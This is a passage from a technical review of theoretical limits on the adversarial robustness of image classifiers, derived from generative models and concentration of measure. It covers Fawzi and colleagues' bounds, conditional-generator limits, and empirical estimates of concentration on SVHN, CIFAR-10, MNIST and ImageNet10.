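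The estimate of ω_κ(*t*) used 100 sampled latent vectors *z*. For each, 1,000 steps of gradient ascent adjusted a second vector *z*′, within *t* of *z*, to make the images *g*(*z*) and *g*(*z*′) differ as much as possible. This gave 100 values of *s*ₜ, and the estimate is the value that a share κ of them exceed. Trying several values of *t* can lower the limit further.

### The limits and the measured robustness

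All entries below except the error rates are 25th percentiles, so a quarter of the generated images have a radius no larger than the value shown. Fawzi and colleagues divided latent distances by the average norm of a latent vector and image distances by the average norm of an image.

| | Error rate | Latent space | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: limit** | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
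| LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| **CIFAR-10: limit** | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The SVHN limit rules out very little, since a change of 36% of an image's norm is plainly visible. The CIFAR-10 limit is stricter, but the classifiers fall far short of both. The SVHN networks and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network each have an in-distribution robustness of about a twelfth of the limit for their dataset. For unconstrained changes, the robustness of the same CIFAR-10 network is one fiftieth of the limit.

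Adversarial training made the Wide ResNet about ten times as robust to unconstrained changes but only 1.4 times as robust to changes within the generator's range. Most of the benefit therefore came from resisting changes that the generator cannot produce. The network's error rate also rose from 3.9% to 16%.

Fawzi and colleagues also note that on SVHN the ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness approaches 2 as the networks become more complex, falling from 8.5 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. They connect this with Theorem 2, which shows how to modify any classifier so that the ratio is at most 2. But the theorem does not imply that ordinary networks will approach this ratio, and on CIFAR-10 they don't. The ratio there is 21 for VGG and 30 for the more accurate Wide ResNet.

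### Where does the gap come from?

The limit in latent space does not depend on ω, so a gap there must have some other cause than the smoothness condition.

On SVHN, the latent limit is about 2.5 times the measured robustness, while the image limit is 11 to 12 times the measured in-distribution robustness. Most of the gap therefore comes from converting latent distances to image distances, which adds a factor of 4 to 5. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the largest image change that a latent move of a given length can cause, but an attacker can choose a direction in which the image changes much less. Fawzi and colleagues therefore regard the smoothness condition as the conservative part of their bound.

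This explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, where the latent gap is already a factor of 4.4 for the adversarially trained network and 6.4 for VGG, and the conversion to images adds a factor of only about 3. These factors are ratios of percentiles, so the split between them is rough. A better estimate of ω could not close the latent gap. Closing it would take a classifier with a much flatter decision boundary in latent space.

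### What is 10% of an image's norm?

An image's norm depends on which pixel value counts as zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 pixel values average about 0.47 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image has a norm of about 30, and the limit of 0.10 is an ℓ2 change of about 3.0. DCGANs, however, normally produce values from −1 to 1, where zero is mid-grey. The typical norm is then about 28, so the limit is an ℓ2 change of about 2.8, or 1.4 on the scale from 0 to 1.

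Fawzi and colleagues report only the ratios, so their CIFAR-10 limit is about 1.4 or 3.0, depending on the scale they used. That is about three or six times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The measured figures are surprisingly small in these units. For the adversarially trained network, 0.0020 corresponds to an ℓ2 change of about 0.03 or 0.06, so a quarter of the generated images change label at roughly a tenth of the usual perturbation budget or less. Part of the reason may be that some generated images lie between classes, where any classifier has little margin. The limit and the measurements are comparable because they concern the same generated images, but they are a poor guide to how robust these six networks are on photographs.

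### Why the printed limits are estimates

The inequality with ω_κ is a theorem, but 0.36 and 0.10 are not proved bounds, because Fawzi and colleagues estimated ω_κ numerically. An upper bound on robustness needs an upper bound on *s*ₜ(*z*), the largest image change near *z*. Gradient ascent gives only a lower bound, because there may be a point near *z* whose image is farther from *g*(*z*) than that of the *z*′ it finds. If it stops at a local maximum, the estimated limit is too low, and a classifier could in principle exceed it.

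Sampling adds a second error, which can make the estimate too high or too low. With 100 samples, the true 75th percentile has about a 95% chance of lying between the 67th and 84th smallest values, a wide range if the generator is much more sensitive in some places than in others. The estimate is worse for small κ. If κ is 0.01, all 100 values have a 37% chance of lying below the true threshold. If we compute noisy estimates for many values of *t* and keep the lowest, we also tend to pick one that is too low by chance.

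The sampling error would be easy to correct by drawing more vectors or by using, say, the 84th smallest value instead of the 75th. The error from gradient ascent is much harder to remove, because computing a Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. The experiment could not have revealed such an error, because every measured in-distribution radius is at most about a tenth of the limit. Even a limit that was too low by a factor of two would still have been consistent with the data.

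An upper bound can be proved, but for a DCGAN it is far too large to use. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, Jordan and Dimakis (2021) enclosed all the values each layer can take in a simple shape called a zonotope, then passed similar enclosures backwards through the derivative calculation. For their own CIFAR-10 DCGAN, also with 100 latent numbers, the average bound was 2.11 million. It limits the total change over all pixel values divided by the largest change to any latent number, and it holds when no latent number moves by more than 0.05. With this bound, a move of 0.05 could change the pixel values by up to 105,500 in total. But the 3,072 outputs lie between −1 and 1, so their total change can never exceed 6,144.

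An older method gave a bound 31 times larger still. Jordan and Dimakis's best bound for any CIFAR-10 generator was 2,260, for a small variational autoencoder (a generator trained to reconstruct images from a compressed code). Over the same move, this bound allows an average change of up to 0.04 per pixel value, which is informative. However, proving the limit would require such a bound for longer moves and for most of latent space, not just for small boxes around sampled vectors.

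### From generated images to real ones

Even an exact ω would give a limit for generated images only. Theorem 4 of Fawzi and colleagues extends the result to real images by adding a term for the difference between the two distributions. Suppose we pair real images with generated ones so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. That average is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the distributions, which we call *W*. If ω is concave, the average robustness radius on real images satisfies

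$$\mathbb E\,r_{\text{unc}}(x)\ \le\ \omega\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\varphi(a_i)-a_i\,\Phi(-a_i)\big]\Big)+W,$$

where φ is the standard normal density and, as before, *a*ᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The sum is an upper bound on the average latent distance to a different label. Theorem 1 bounds the share of latent vectors farther than *t* from another label by the sum of Φ(−*a*ᵢ − *t*) over the labels, and integrating this over all *t* gives the expression in brackets. Because ω is concave, the average image distance is at most ω of the average latent distance.

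The term *W* comes from pairing each real image *X* with a generated image *X*′. If the classifier gives them different labels, changing *X* to *X*′ is enough to change the label. If it gives them the same label, we can go from *X* to *X*′ and then to the nearest generated image with another label. Either way, the smallest change that gives *X* a different label is no larger than the distance from *X* to *X*′ plus the in-distribution robustness at *X*′. Averaging over the pairs gives the theorem. The bound is for unconstrained robustness because a real image need not lie in the generator's range.

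For ten equally common classes, the average latent distance is at most 0.47. Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler expression, log(4π log *K*)/√(2 log *K*), which comes to 1.57. For 1,000 classes, the values are 0.28 and 1.20. The simpler expression shows that the first term tends to zero as the number of classes grows, provided that ω is continuous and ω(0) = 0, but the exact sum is better for computing a limit.

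Theorem 4 bounds an average, so it is weaker than a statement about percentiles. An average radius of 2 implies only that at least half of the images have a radius of 4 or less. Theorem 4 also requires the exact ω. The exceptions allowed by ω_κ could change the average a lot, because two CIFAR-10 images can be up to √3072 ≈ 55 apart when pixel values range from 0 to 1. Exceptions at 1% of latent vectors could add up to 0.55 to the average.

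### How large is the Wasserstein distance?

Fawzi and colleagues give no value of *W* for SVHN or CIFAR-10, so the limits they report apply to the images that the DCGANs generate. Extending those limits to photographs requires *W* to be small.

*W* cannot be zero for a generator with 100 latent numbers, because such a generator cannot reproduce independent noise in 3,072 pixel values, and *W* is at least the average distance from a photograph to the nearest image the generator can produce. Camera noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255 has an ℓ2 length of about √3072/255 = 0.22, which is nearly half the usual budget. Any visible differences between generated images and photographs would add to this distance.

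One way to estimate *W* is to draw equally many real and generated images and find the pairing with the smallest average distance. On average this overestimates *W*, which is the safe direction for an upper bound on robustness, but the overestimate is likely to be enormous. Two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even with a perfect generator, the best pairing of a few thousand images would match most of them with a quite different picture.

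Adding more images improves the estimate only slowly. Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, use a bound on the error in estimating the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is related to *W* and never smaller than it, from *B* samples. If one of the distributions lies on a smooth surface of dimension *m* > 4, the bound shrinks in proportion to *B*^(−2/*m*). For *m* = 30, halving the bound takes 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times as many images, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 in total. Fukumizu and colleagues note that published estimates of the dimension of CIFAR-10 vary but are usually below 100. The actual error may fall faster than the bound, but this is not guaranteed.

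In principle, one could bound *W* without sampling by working out how errors in a trained model affect the images it produces. *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations* (2026) compares two such bounds for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In the first, the error in the images shrinks only logarithmically as the model's error shrinks. In the second, it shrinks in proportion, but with an exponentially large constant. Both bounds leave out the last moments of denoising, so neither gives a usable value of *W*.

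### Could a modern generator give a better limit?

Diffusion models, and the closely related flow models, produce far more convincing images than a DCGAN, so *W* should be smaller. If the sampling steps add no fresh noise, the final image is a function of the starting noise alone. That function is a generator *g* with as many latent numbers as pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Theorem 1 applies to it directly, but ω is again missing.

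Several results show that ω is finite under suitable conditions. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) proves that the ideal noise-to-image map is Lipschitz if the data distribution is regular enough. For actual samplers, *Learning Single Index Models with Diffusion Priors* (2025) bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole process by multiplying the constants of its steps. This product grows quickly, so fifty steps that each stretch distances by up to 20% give a bound of about 9,100.

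Part of the difficulty comes from the images themselves. If the data form well-separated clusters, the map from noise to images must send some nearby noise vectors to different clusters, stretching the distance between them. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a bound on this stretching for mixtures of Gaussians, which increases with the separation of their centres. If the clusters are classes, the stretching is greatest where the label changes, so a small latent distance to another label can correspond to a large image distance.

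The last steps of sampling are also hard to bound. A flow model moves each point along a velocity field while time *t* runs from 0 to 1. A standard argument bounds the logarithm of the overall stretching by the integral over time of the velocity field's Lipschitz constant. According to *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026), the general bound on that constant grows like 1/(1 − *t*), whose integral up to *t* = 1 is infinite. Under stronger assumptions on the data, the bound grows more slowly and its integral is finite.

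*Fractals made Practical* (2026) proves that with an ideally trained model, the early, high-noise steps bring nearby points closer together for any images with bounded pixel values. Later steps can push points apart in directions where the images vary a lot. Measurements on a CIFAR-10 model in *Universal Local Error and Realized Amplification for the First-Order EDM Predictor* (2026) are consistent with this. Noise falls from 80 to 0.002 during sampling, and the estimated margin for contraction is positive only at noise levels above about 8.9. The paper adds that these measurements do not bound the global Lipschitz constant.

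*Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) shows that the generated images share some of the concentration properties of a Gaussian distribution if we assume, optimistically, that no denoising step pushes points apart. Its evidence for this assumption is that the norm of the partly denoised image fell at every step in 10,240 runs of a model trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures. That does not establish the assumption, because a step could shorten every vector and still move two neighbouring ones far apart.

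Contraction alone would not give a useful limit. The CIFAR-10 model above starts from noise with a standard deviation of 80, so sampling first multiplies a standard normal vector by 80. Even if every later step were a contraction, the Lipschitz constant could be as high as 80. The limit on the median radius for ten equal classes would then be 0.36 × 80 ≈ 29 on the pixel scale from −1 to 1, about the norm of an entire image. A limit of 10% of the norm would require proof that the later steps together shrink distances roughly tenfold, in every direction and for most starting points.

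A better generator may also be less smooth. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) compares three image models of increasing quality on the same noisy ImageNet images. The better models respond more strongly to small changes in their input, especially in the early and middle denoising steps. This result covers single denoising steps, and the whole sampler may not behave the same way. If it does, replacing a DCGAN with a better model would reduce *W* and increase ω, so the sum in Theorem 4 could rise or fall.

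Some of the numerical tools for a new estimate already exist. *Conditioning Matters* (2026) estimates the sensitivity of a diffusion model's velocity field without storing the full matrix of derivatives, which would be too large. It reports the 95th percentile to exclude rare spikes, which is reasonable for image editing, its purpose. But an upper limit on robustness must account for the spikes, either by including them or by subtracting their share, as the inequality with ω_κ does.

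The CIFAR-10 experiment by Fukumizu and colleagues comes closer to what Theorem 1 requires, because it examines the whole map from noise to image. They trained a flow model and moved its starting noise by 0.55. The image barely changed when they moved the noise in random directions. Moving it in the few most sensitive directions altered the shape of an aeroplane or the front of a car, without turning either into a different object.

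By Theorem 1, however, at least two thirds of all starting vectors lie within 0.55 of one with a different label, for any classifier that uses ten labels equally often. The published pictures don't contradict this because they cover only two starting vectors, and the direction that leads to another label need not be random or among those that change the image most.

To recompute the limit, one would run Fawzi and colleagues' procedure on such a model, searching around many starting vectors for the largest image change within a fixed latent distance. Each ascent step would differentiate through the entire sampling process, which takes a lot of computation but is feasible for small images. The estimated limit would still err on the low side, for the same reason as in 2018.

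## Does the limit hold when each class of images has its own generator?

A smooth generator that can produce the faces of two people will also produce faces in between. For example, it turns the average of the two faces' latent vectors into another likely face, and a classifier that has to choose between the two people can easily get it wrong. A conference reviewer of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues objected that the class boundary running through such faces is "imaginary", because no real data lie there. The theorem shows that many generated images are close to a boundary, but these may be images that nobody would ask a classifier to label, whereas neural networks fail on real photographs.

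The reviewer compared the limit to Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because classes overlap, but still called the paper a significant contribution. One way to avoid images that fall between classes is to give each class its own generator. The 2018 theorem then gives almost no limit on robustness, but a similar limit holds for classifiers that already make some mistakes.

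### How many images lie between classes?

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to make the objection precise. Suppose that real images form two equally common classes, and that every image in one class is at least a distance *D* from every image in the other. Let the generator have Lipschitz constant *L* and produce each class with the same probability *p*. The latent vectors of the two classes are then at least *D*/*L* apart, so Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *D*/*L*) can be at most 1 − *p*. This gives *p* ≤ Φ(−*D*/2*L*), and the share of generated images that belong to neither class is at least

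$$2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{D}{2L}\Big)-1.$$

If *D* = *L*, at least 38% of the generator's images lie between the classes. If *D* is a tenth of *L*, at least 4% do. A generator can make fewer such images by producing one class too rarely, but that is also an error. Salmona and colleagues proved that, whatever the proportions of the classes it produces, the generated and real probabilities of some set of images must differ by at least Φ(*D*/2*L*) − ½, which is 19 percentage points for *D* = *L*.

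By Theorem 1, for two equally common labels, at least a fraction 2Φ(η/*L*) − 1 of the generated images have a radius of at most η. At η = *D*/2, this bound equals the formula above. If a classifier gives every image the label of the nearest real class, no change smaller than *D*/2 can alter its answer on a genuine image. So for changes up to *D*/2, all the fragile images guaranteed by the theorem could be in-between ones. The reviewer is therefore right about small changes if the classes are well separated.

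Salmona and colleagues say it is an open question whether photographs form separate classes in this sense. They trained a GAN, a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model on noisy copies of just two images, a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 7. The GAN and the autoencoder failed to reproduce the data. The diffusion model kept the digits apart but got their proportions wrong. All three did better on the full set of 3s and 7s from the MNIST dataset, probably because the two classes are less sharply separated there. Salmona and colleagues also suggest that the success of GANs on celebrity portraits may mean that faces do not fall into well-separated groups. If so, a face between those of two people is often one that somebody could have, which weakens the reviewer's example but not the general point.

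A generator could also avoid in-between images by changing abruptly from one class to the other. In *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out how abrupt this change must be, without assuming any overall Lipschitz constant. If two equally common classes are separated by a gap of width Δ, and 1% of generated images fall in that gap, then the generator's local stretching factor, averaged over the latent vectors that produce those images, must be at least about 40Δ. For a gap of 5, that is 200. The result also covers diffusion models that sample in a finite number of steps.

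If classes are separate, neither a smooth generator nor an accurate one gives a useful limit on robustness to small changes in real images. Treating the steep spots as exceptions doesn't help, because the latent vectors near them are the ones the theorem counts as close to another label.

### Jumps between classes, and human vision

Fawzi and colleagues allow the generator to jump between classes if ω(0) is above zero, and they count class-conditional generators as non-smooth because each class uses a different function. We can write ten class generators as a single one by adding a latent number that determines the class. The image jumps whenever that number crosses from one class's interval to the next, so ω(0) must be at least as large as the largest jump. Two random CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart, so for images like these the theorem would place no limit on robustness to changes smaller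 than roughly 20, which is forty times the usual ℓ2 budget.

They also argue from the theorem that if human vision is robust to small changes, natural images have no smooth, high-dimensional generator. They therefore recommend low-dimensional, non-smooth generators. They add that 100-dimensional latent spaces don't yet lead to a contradiction, because the limits on robustness are still large enough for human vision to satisfy.

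The argument depends on its premise about people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested it on animal photographs, each with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1. They showed each altered image for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose one of nine categories. Changes computed from an ordinary network had very little effect, but changes with an ℓ2 size of 30 computed from a network trained to resist attacks altered about 90% of people's answers. In another experiment, the researchers picked a category in advance, and changes of the same size led people to choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

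Random changes of size 30 do not have this effect, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But a change of 30 is easy to see, because it shifts pixel values by a root mean square of about 20 out of 255 brightness levels. People therefore seem robust to the faint patterns that fool ordinary networks, but not to every change that is small compared with the distance between photographs.

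Measured per pixel in the same way, the 2018 limit for CIFAR-10 is 6 or 14 levels, depending on the pixel scale, and it applies to only a quarter of the images. The image sizes are too different for a close comparison, but the figures are near enough that human vision is not a clear reason to reject a smooth generator. It is also debatable whether the people were wrong, since the correct label has arguably changed if most viewers now see a frog where there was a dog.

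### Enlarging the set of errors

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit that does not require a path between classes. Class *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the images and has its own generator *g*ᵢ, which again takes a standard normal vector as input. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the altered image a wrong label, so turning one person's face into another's does not count if the classifier labels the new face correctly.

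The smoothness condition is local and permits exceptions. For all but a share δ of latent vectors *z*, it requires

$$\|g_i(z')-g_i(z)\|\ \le\ L\,\|z'-z\|_2\quad\text{for every } z' \text{ within } r \text{ of } z.$$

The proof enlarges the set of errors, as in the adapted version of the 2018 proof, but separately for each class. If the classifier's error rate on class *i* is α*ᵢ*, the latent vectors within ε/*L* of an error have probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α*ᵢ*) + ε/*L*). As long as ε/*L* is no larger than *r*, all but a share δ of these vectors produce an image within ε of a misclassified one. Both images come from the same generator, so the correct label is *i* for both. Averaging over the classes gives

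$$\text{robust accuracy at }\varepsilon\ \le\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_i)+\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\Big)+\delta.$$

A class without errors adds nothing to the sum, so the limit requires assuming an error rate above zero. But in-between images are not a problem for the limit, as long as each generator produces only images of its own class.

Zhang and colleagues present the bound as solving a problem that the 2018 paper had left open. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) had already covered the case of one Lipschitz generator per class, as an example of a theorem about a wider family of distributions. That theorem also enlarges the set of errors and requires some errors to begin with. It is less precise because it gives no information until ε reaches *L*√(2 log(1/α*ᵢ*)). For an error rate of 5% this is 2.45*L*, and at that distance the isoperimetric inequality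 already shows that 79% of the class is vulnerable.

### A 5% error rate

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of every class wrong, ε/*L* = 1, and δ is negligible. Then Φ⁻¹(0.05) = −1.645, adding 1 gives −0.645, and Φ(−0.645) is 26%, so the classifier's robust accuracy can't be above 74%. Zhang and colleagues put this limit at 75% for any classifier with an error rate of at least 5%.

The 75% ceiling assumes an error rate of 5% in every class. With ten equally common classes, a classifier could also reach an overall error rate of 5% by getting half of one class wrong and making no mistakes on the other nine. At least Φ(0 + 1) = 84% of the images in that one class would be vulnerable, but that is only 8.4% of all images, so the ceiling rises to 91.6%. The ceiling is higher because one large set of errors has less boundary than ten small ones, and fewer images are close to it. Zhang and colleagues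 prove that this concentrated arrangement gives the correct bound when only the overall error rate is known. The 75% figure comes from their second bound, which assumes an error rate for each class.

### Generated digits and ImageNet10

Zhang and colleagues applied the bound to two conditional GANs, which take the desired class as an extra input. ACGAN, trained on MNIST, generated handwritten digits. BigGAN generated images of ten ImageNet classes chosen to match those of CIFAR-10. They reduced the BigGAN images to 32 × 32 pixels and called the resulting dataset ImageNet10. They trained classifiers on the generated images and tested them on 10,000 more from the same generator, so the limit and the measurements apply to the same distribution.

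The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly alters the image to increase the classifier's error and reduces the total change whenever it exceeds the permitted size. The limits assume error rates of 1.5% for the digits and 15% for ImageNet10, close to those of the best classifiers.

| | No attack | ℓ2 size 1 | ℓ2 size 2 | ℓ2 size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generated digits: limit** | – | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
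| Certified training | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial training | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| **ImageNet10: limit** | – | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
| TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet10, the gap between its measured accuracy and the limit grows from 15 percentage points at size 1 to 52 at size 3. A stronger attack could only lower the measured accuracy, so the real gap may be larger.

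But training methods have improved since 2020. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that training on diffusion-generated images, and aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model, consistently improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Classifiers trained this way might well come closer to the limit.

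### What does the assumed error contribute?

Most of the ImageNet10 limit comes from the assumed error rate. A classifier that gets 15% of images wrong without any attack has a robust accuracy of at most 85%, whatever the generator. Allowing changes of size 2 lowers this limit by only about three points, to 81.8%, whereas attacks of the same size lowered the TRADES network's accuracy by 34 points.

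A Lipschitz constant of about 15 reproduces all three published limits for ImageNet10, so we can use it to estimate the limit at other error rates. For changes of size 2, the limit would be 93.6% if the error rate were 5% in every class, and 98.7% if it were 1%. At the original error rate, the attacker would need changes of size about 15 to bring the limit down to 50%.

Like the 75% figure, these limits assume the same error rate in every class. With ten equally common classes, a classifier could reach a 15% overall error rate by misclassifying every image in one class and half the images in another. The upper limit on its accuracy under attacks of size 2 would then be about 84.5%, barely below its 85% accuracy without an attack.

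The 15% describes the networks of 2020 rather than the images. Zhang and colleagues assume that every image has one correct label, so a perfect classifier exists in principle, and their theorem does not restrict it. If the classes overlapped, the Bayes error would be a minimum for α and the limit would apply to every classifier, but they did not estimate the Bayes error.

### One generator for all ten digits

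Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on all the MNIST digits together and estimated its Lipschitz constant as 27.01. The conditional generator's estimates for single digits included 7.8 for the 3s and 10.3 for the 4s. Lower values are expected for single digits because two images of the same digit usually differ less than images of different digits, and a generator for one class does not have to produce those larger differences.

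They report that, with the constant of 27.01, the 2018 bound is vacuous for changes smaller than 3 because it permits a robust accuracy above 100%. This must refer to one of the simplified formulas in the 2018 paper, since the general sum in Theorem 1 can never be negative. For ten equally common labels and ε/*L* = 3/27.01 = 0.11, that sum implies that at least 18% of generated images have a radius of 3 or less. At least 6% have a radius of 1 or less.

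In this case the single generator therefore gives a stricter limit than the conditional one. At most 82% of its images can keep their label under all changes up to size 3, whereas the conditional limit allows a robust accuracy of 97.2%. But the reviewer's objection applies again, because the other 18% may consist largely of shapes between two digits. The conditional limit excludes those shapes, but it then barely restricts the robust accuracy of a classifier with few errors.

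### Sampling and the Lipschitz constant

Zhang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constants by random sampling. For each class they drew 1,000 latent vectors, and for each vector 2,000 neighbours within a distance of 0.5. They recorded the largest ratio of image change to latent change for each vector, then used a value near the top of the 1,000 results, corresponding to δ = 0.001, as the estimate. As they acknowledge, this underestimates the true constant, which makes the limit on robustness too low.

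The error could be large, because a random direction in a space of 120 dimensions is unlikely to be close to the steepest one. In the extreme case of a generator that responds to only one direction, the largest stretching found among 2,000 random directions would typically be about a third of the true maximum. Fawzi and colleagues used gradient ascent, which searches for the steep directions and should do better.

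For ImageNet10, even an error this large would barely change the published limits. If the true constant were 45 instead of 15, the limit for perturbations of size 2 would rise from 81.8% to 84.0%. The constant's estimate would matter much more at perturbation sizes where the limit was far below 85%.

### Attacks that stay within the generator's range

The wide gap in the table could mean that the classifiers are poor or that the limit is loose. To find out more, Zhang and colleagues attacked the classifiers with images that the generator itself can produce. For a test image *x* of class *y*, they searched for a latent vector *z* that minimises

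$$\|g_y(z)-x\|_2+\lambda\cdot\text{loss},$$

where the loss is small when the classifier mislabels *g*ᵧ(*z*). They adjusted the weight λ by binary search and counted only successes within the permitted distance of *x*. For ImageNet10 they began each search at the latent vector that had produced *x*, because other starting points did not lead to an image close enough to it.

The classifiers withstood these attacks much better than ordinary PGD, and their accuracy came closer to the theoretical limit, especially on ImageNet10. Most of the loss of accuracy in the table therefore comes from changes the generator cannot produce, as Fawzi and colleagues also found on CIFAR-10.

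From any classifier *f*, Zhang and colleagues define another that makes the same errors as *f* on images the generator can produce, and no errors elsewhere. Every image the new classifier gets wrong is within the generator's range, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving that range. Its unconstrained robust accuracy therefore equals the in-distribution robust accuracy of *f*. The best achievable robust accuracy, or intrinsic robustness, must lie between that value and the theoretical limit.

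The theorem proves only that the new classifier exists and gives no way to build it. The classifier has to know the correct label of every image outside the generator's range. The measured lower end is also uncertain because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the search for adversarial images is prone to poor local optima. Agreement with the limit on ImageNet10 is weak evidence, because the limit is so close to the accuracy without an attack that a search that found almost no adversarial images would produce nearly the same result.

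They conclude that earlier claims that adversarial examples are inevitable do not apply to real image distributions. Their results support a narrower claim, that this kind of theorem has not shown adversarial examples to be inevitable for the images their generators produce.

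## Can the limit be estimated from images alone?

The limits described so far depend on a trained generator, either one for all images or one for each class, and apply to the images it produces. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured, without a generator, how far errors must spread among the images in a dataset.

### The concentration function

Let μ(*E*) be the probability that a random image falls in a set *E*, and let the ε-expansion *E*_ε be the set of all images within distance ε of *E*. The concentration function is the smallest probability that an expanded set can have when the original set has probability at least α:

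$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\ \mu(E)\ge\alpha\}.$$

Let *E* be the set of images that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever the classifier's label for the altered image differs from the correct label for that altered image. Then the vulnerable images are exactly those in *E*_ε, so a classifier with an error rate of at least α has a robust accuracy of at most 1 − *h*(α, ε).

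Conversely, given any set *E* of probability at least α, we can define a classifier that is wrong on *E* and right everywhere else, and its robust accuracy is 1 − μ(*E*_ε). So the intrinsic robustness of classifiers with error at least α is exactly 1 − *h*(α, ε). It cannot exceed 1 − α, because *E*_ε contains *E*.

For standard Gaussian vectors and ℓ2 changes, the isoperimetric inequality gives *h*(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε). A few other idealised distributions are also well understood. Justin Gilmer and colleagues proved in 2018 that errors spread quickly on high-dimensional spheres. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody extended the result to a broad family of concentrated distributions, and Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved a related theorem for the unit cube. But photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory,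 treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that does not rule out robustness on real images.

### Searching with boxes and balls

Nobody has a formula for μ on photographs or can search through every possible set. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead estimated the probability of a set by the fraction of sampled images in it, and searched only simple sets. They used unions of balls for ℓ2 changes and everything outside a union of boxes for ℓ∞ changes.

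The sets have to be simple because a search with enough freedom can find a set whose expansion happens to miss the sampled images but covers many new ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that the sampled shares are reliable if neither the sets nor their expansions are too complex. They also proved that the estimate converges to the true concentration function if the number of boxes or balls grows and the number of images grows at least as fast as the fourth power of that number. When they tried sets defined by neural networks, the results were much worse on new images than on the images used for the search.

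The ℓ∞ search assumes that an error set should lie far from dense groups of similar images, because a set near such a group would cover all of it after a small expansion. The algorithm ranks images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, sorts those in the densest regions into clusters and puts a box around each cluster. The error set is everything outside the boxes. The algorithm adjusts the share of images it clusters until the error set has the required probability.

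For CIFAR-10 and an error rate of at least 5%, this search found a set containing 5.9% of test images. Expanding the set by 8/255 raised that share to 18.1%, so a classifier that erred exactly on the original set would have a robust accuracy of 81.9%. An adversarially trained network by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues had reached 47.0% at the same attack size, but with a higher error rate of 12.7%. Repeating the search at that error rate gave a robust accuracy of 70.8%, still far above the network's.

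On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, the network by Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 89.3%, and the search gave a limit of 91.7% at about the same error rate. Because the two figures were so close, Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that this network was near the intrinsic limit, but a better search soon showed that the limit was well above the network's accuracy.

### Searching with half-spaces

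Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched only half-spaces, which are optimal for a standard Gaussian distribution. Half-spaces are also convenient, because a formula gives the distance from any image to one. If the half-space consists of the images with *w*·*x* + *b* ≤ 0, the ℓ∞ distance from an image *x* outside it is

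$$\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|_1},$$

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A half-space therefore expands little if the images vary a lot in the direction *w* while ‖*w*‖₁ is small. The algorithm takes the directions in which the images vary most, raises their entries to various powers, and sets *b* so that the half-space contains a share α of the images.

Prescott and colleagues tested both methods on 30,000 Gaussian vectors of 784 numbers, for which they knew the right answer. With α = 5% and an ℓ∞ change of 1, the smallest possible expansion has a probability of 26.0%. The half-space search found 26.4%, and the box search found 89.8%. With α = 50%, the true value is 84.13%. The half-space search found 84.18%, and the box search found 100%.

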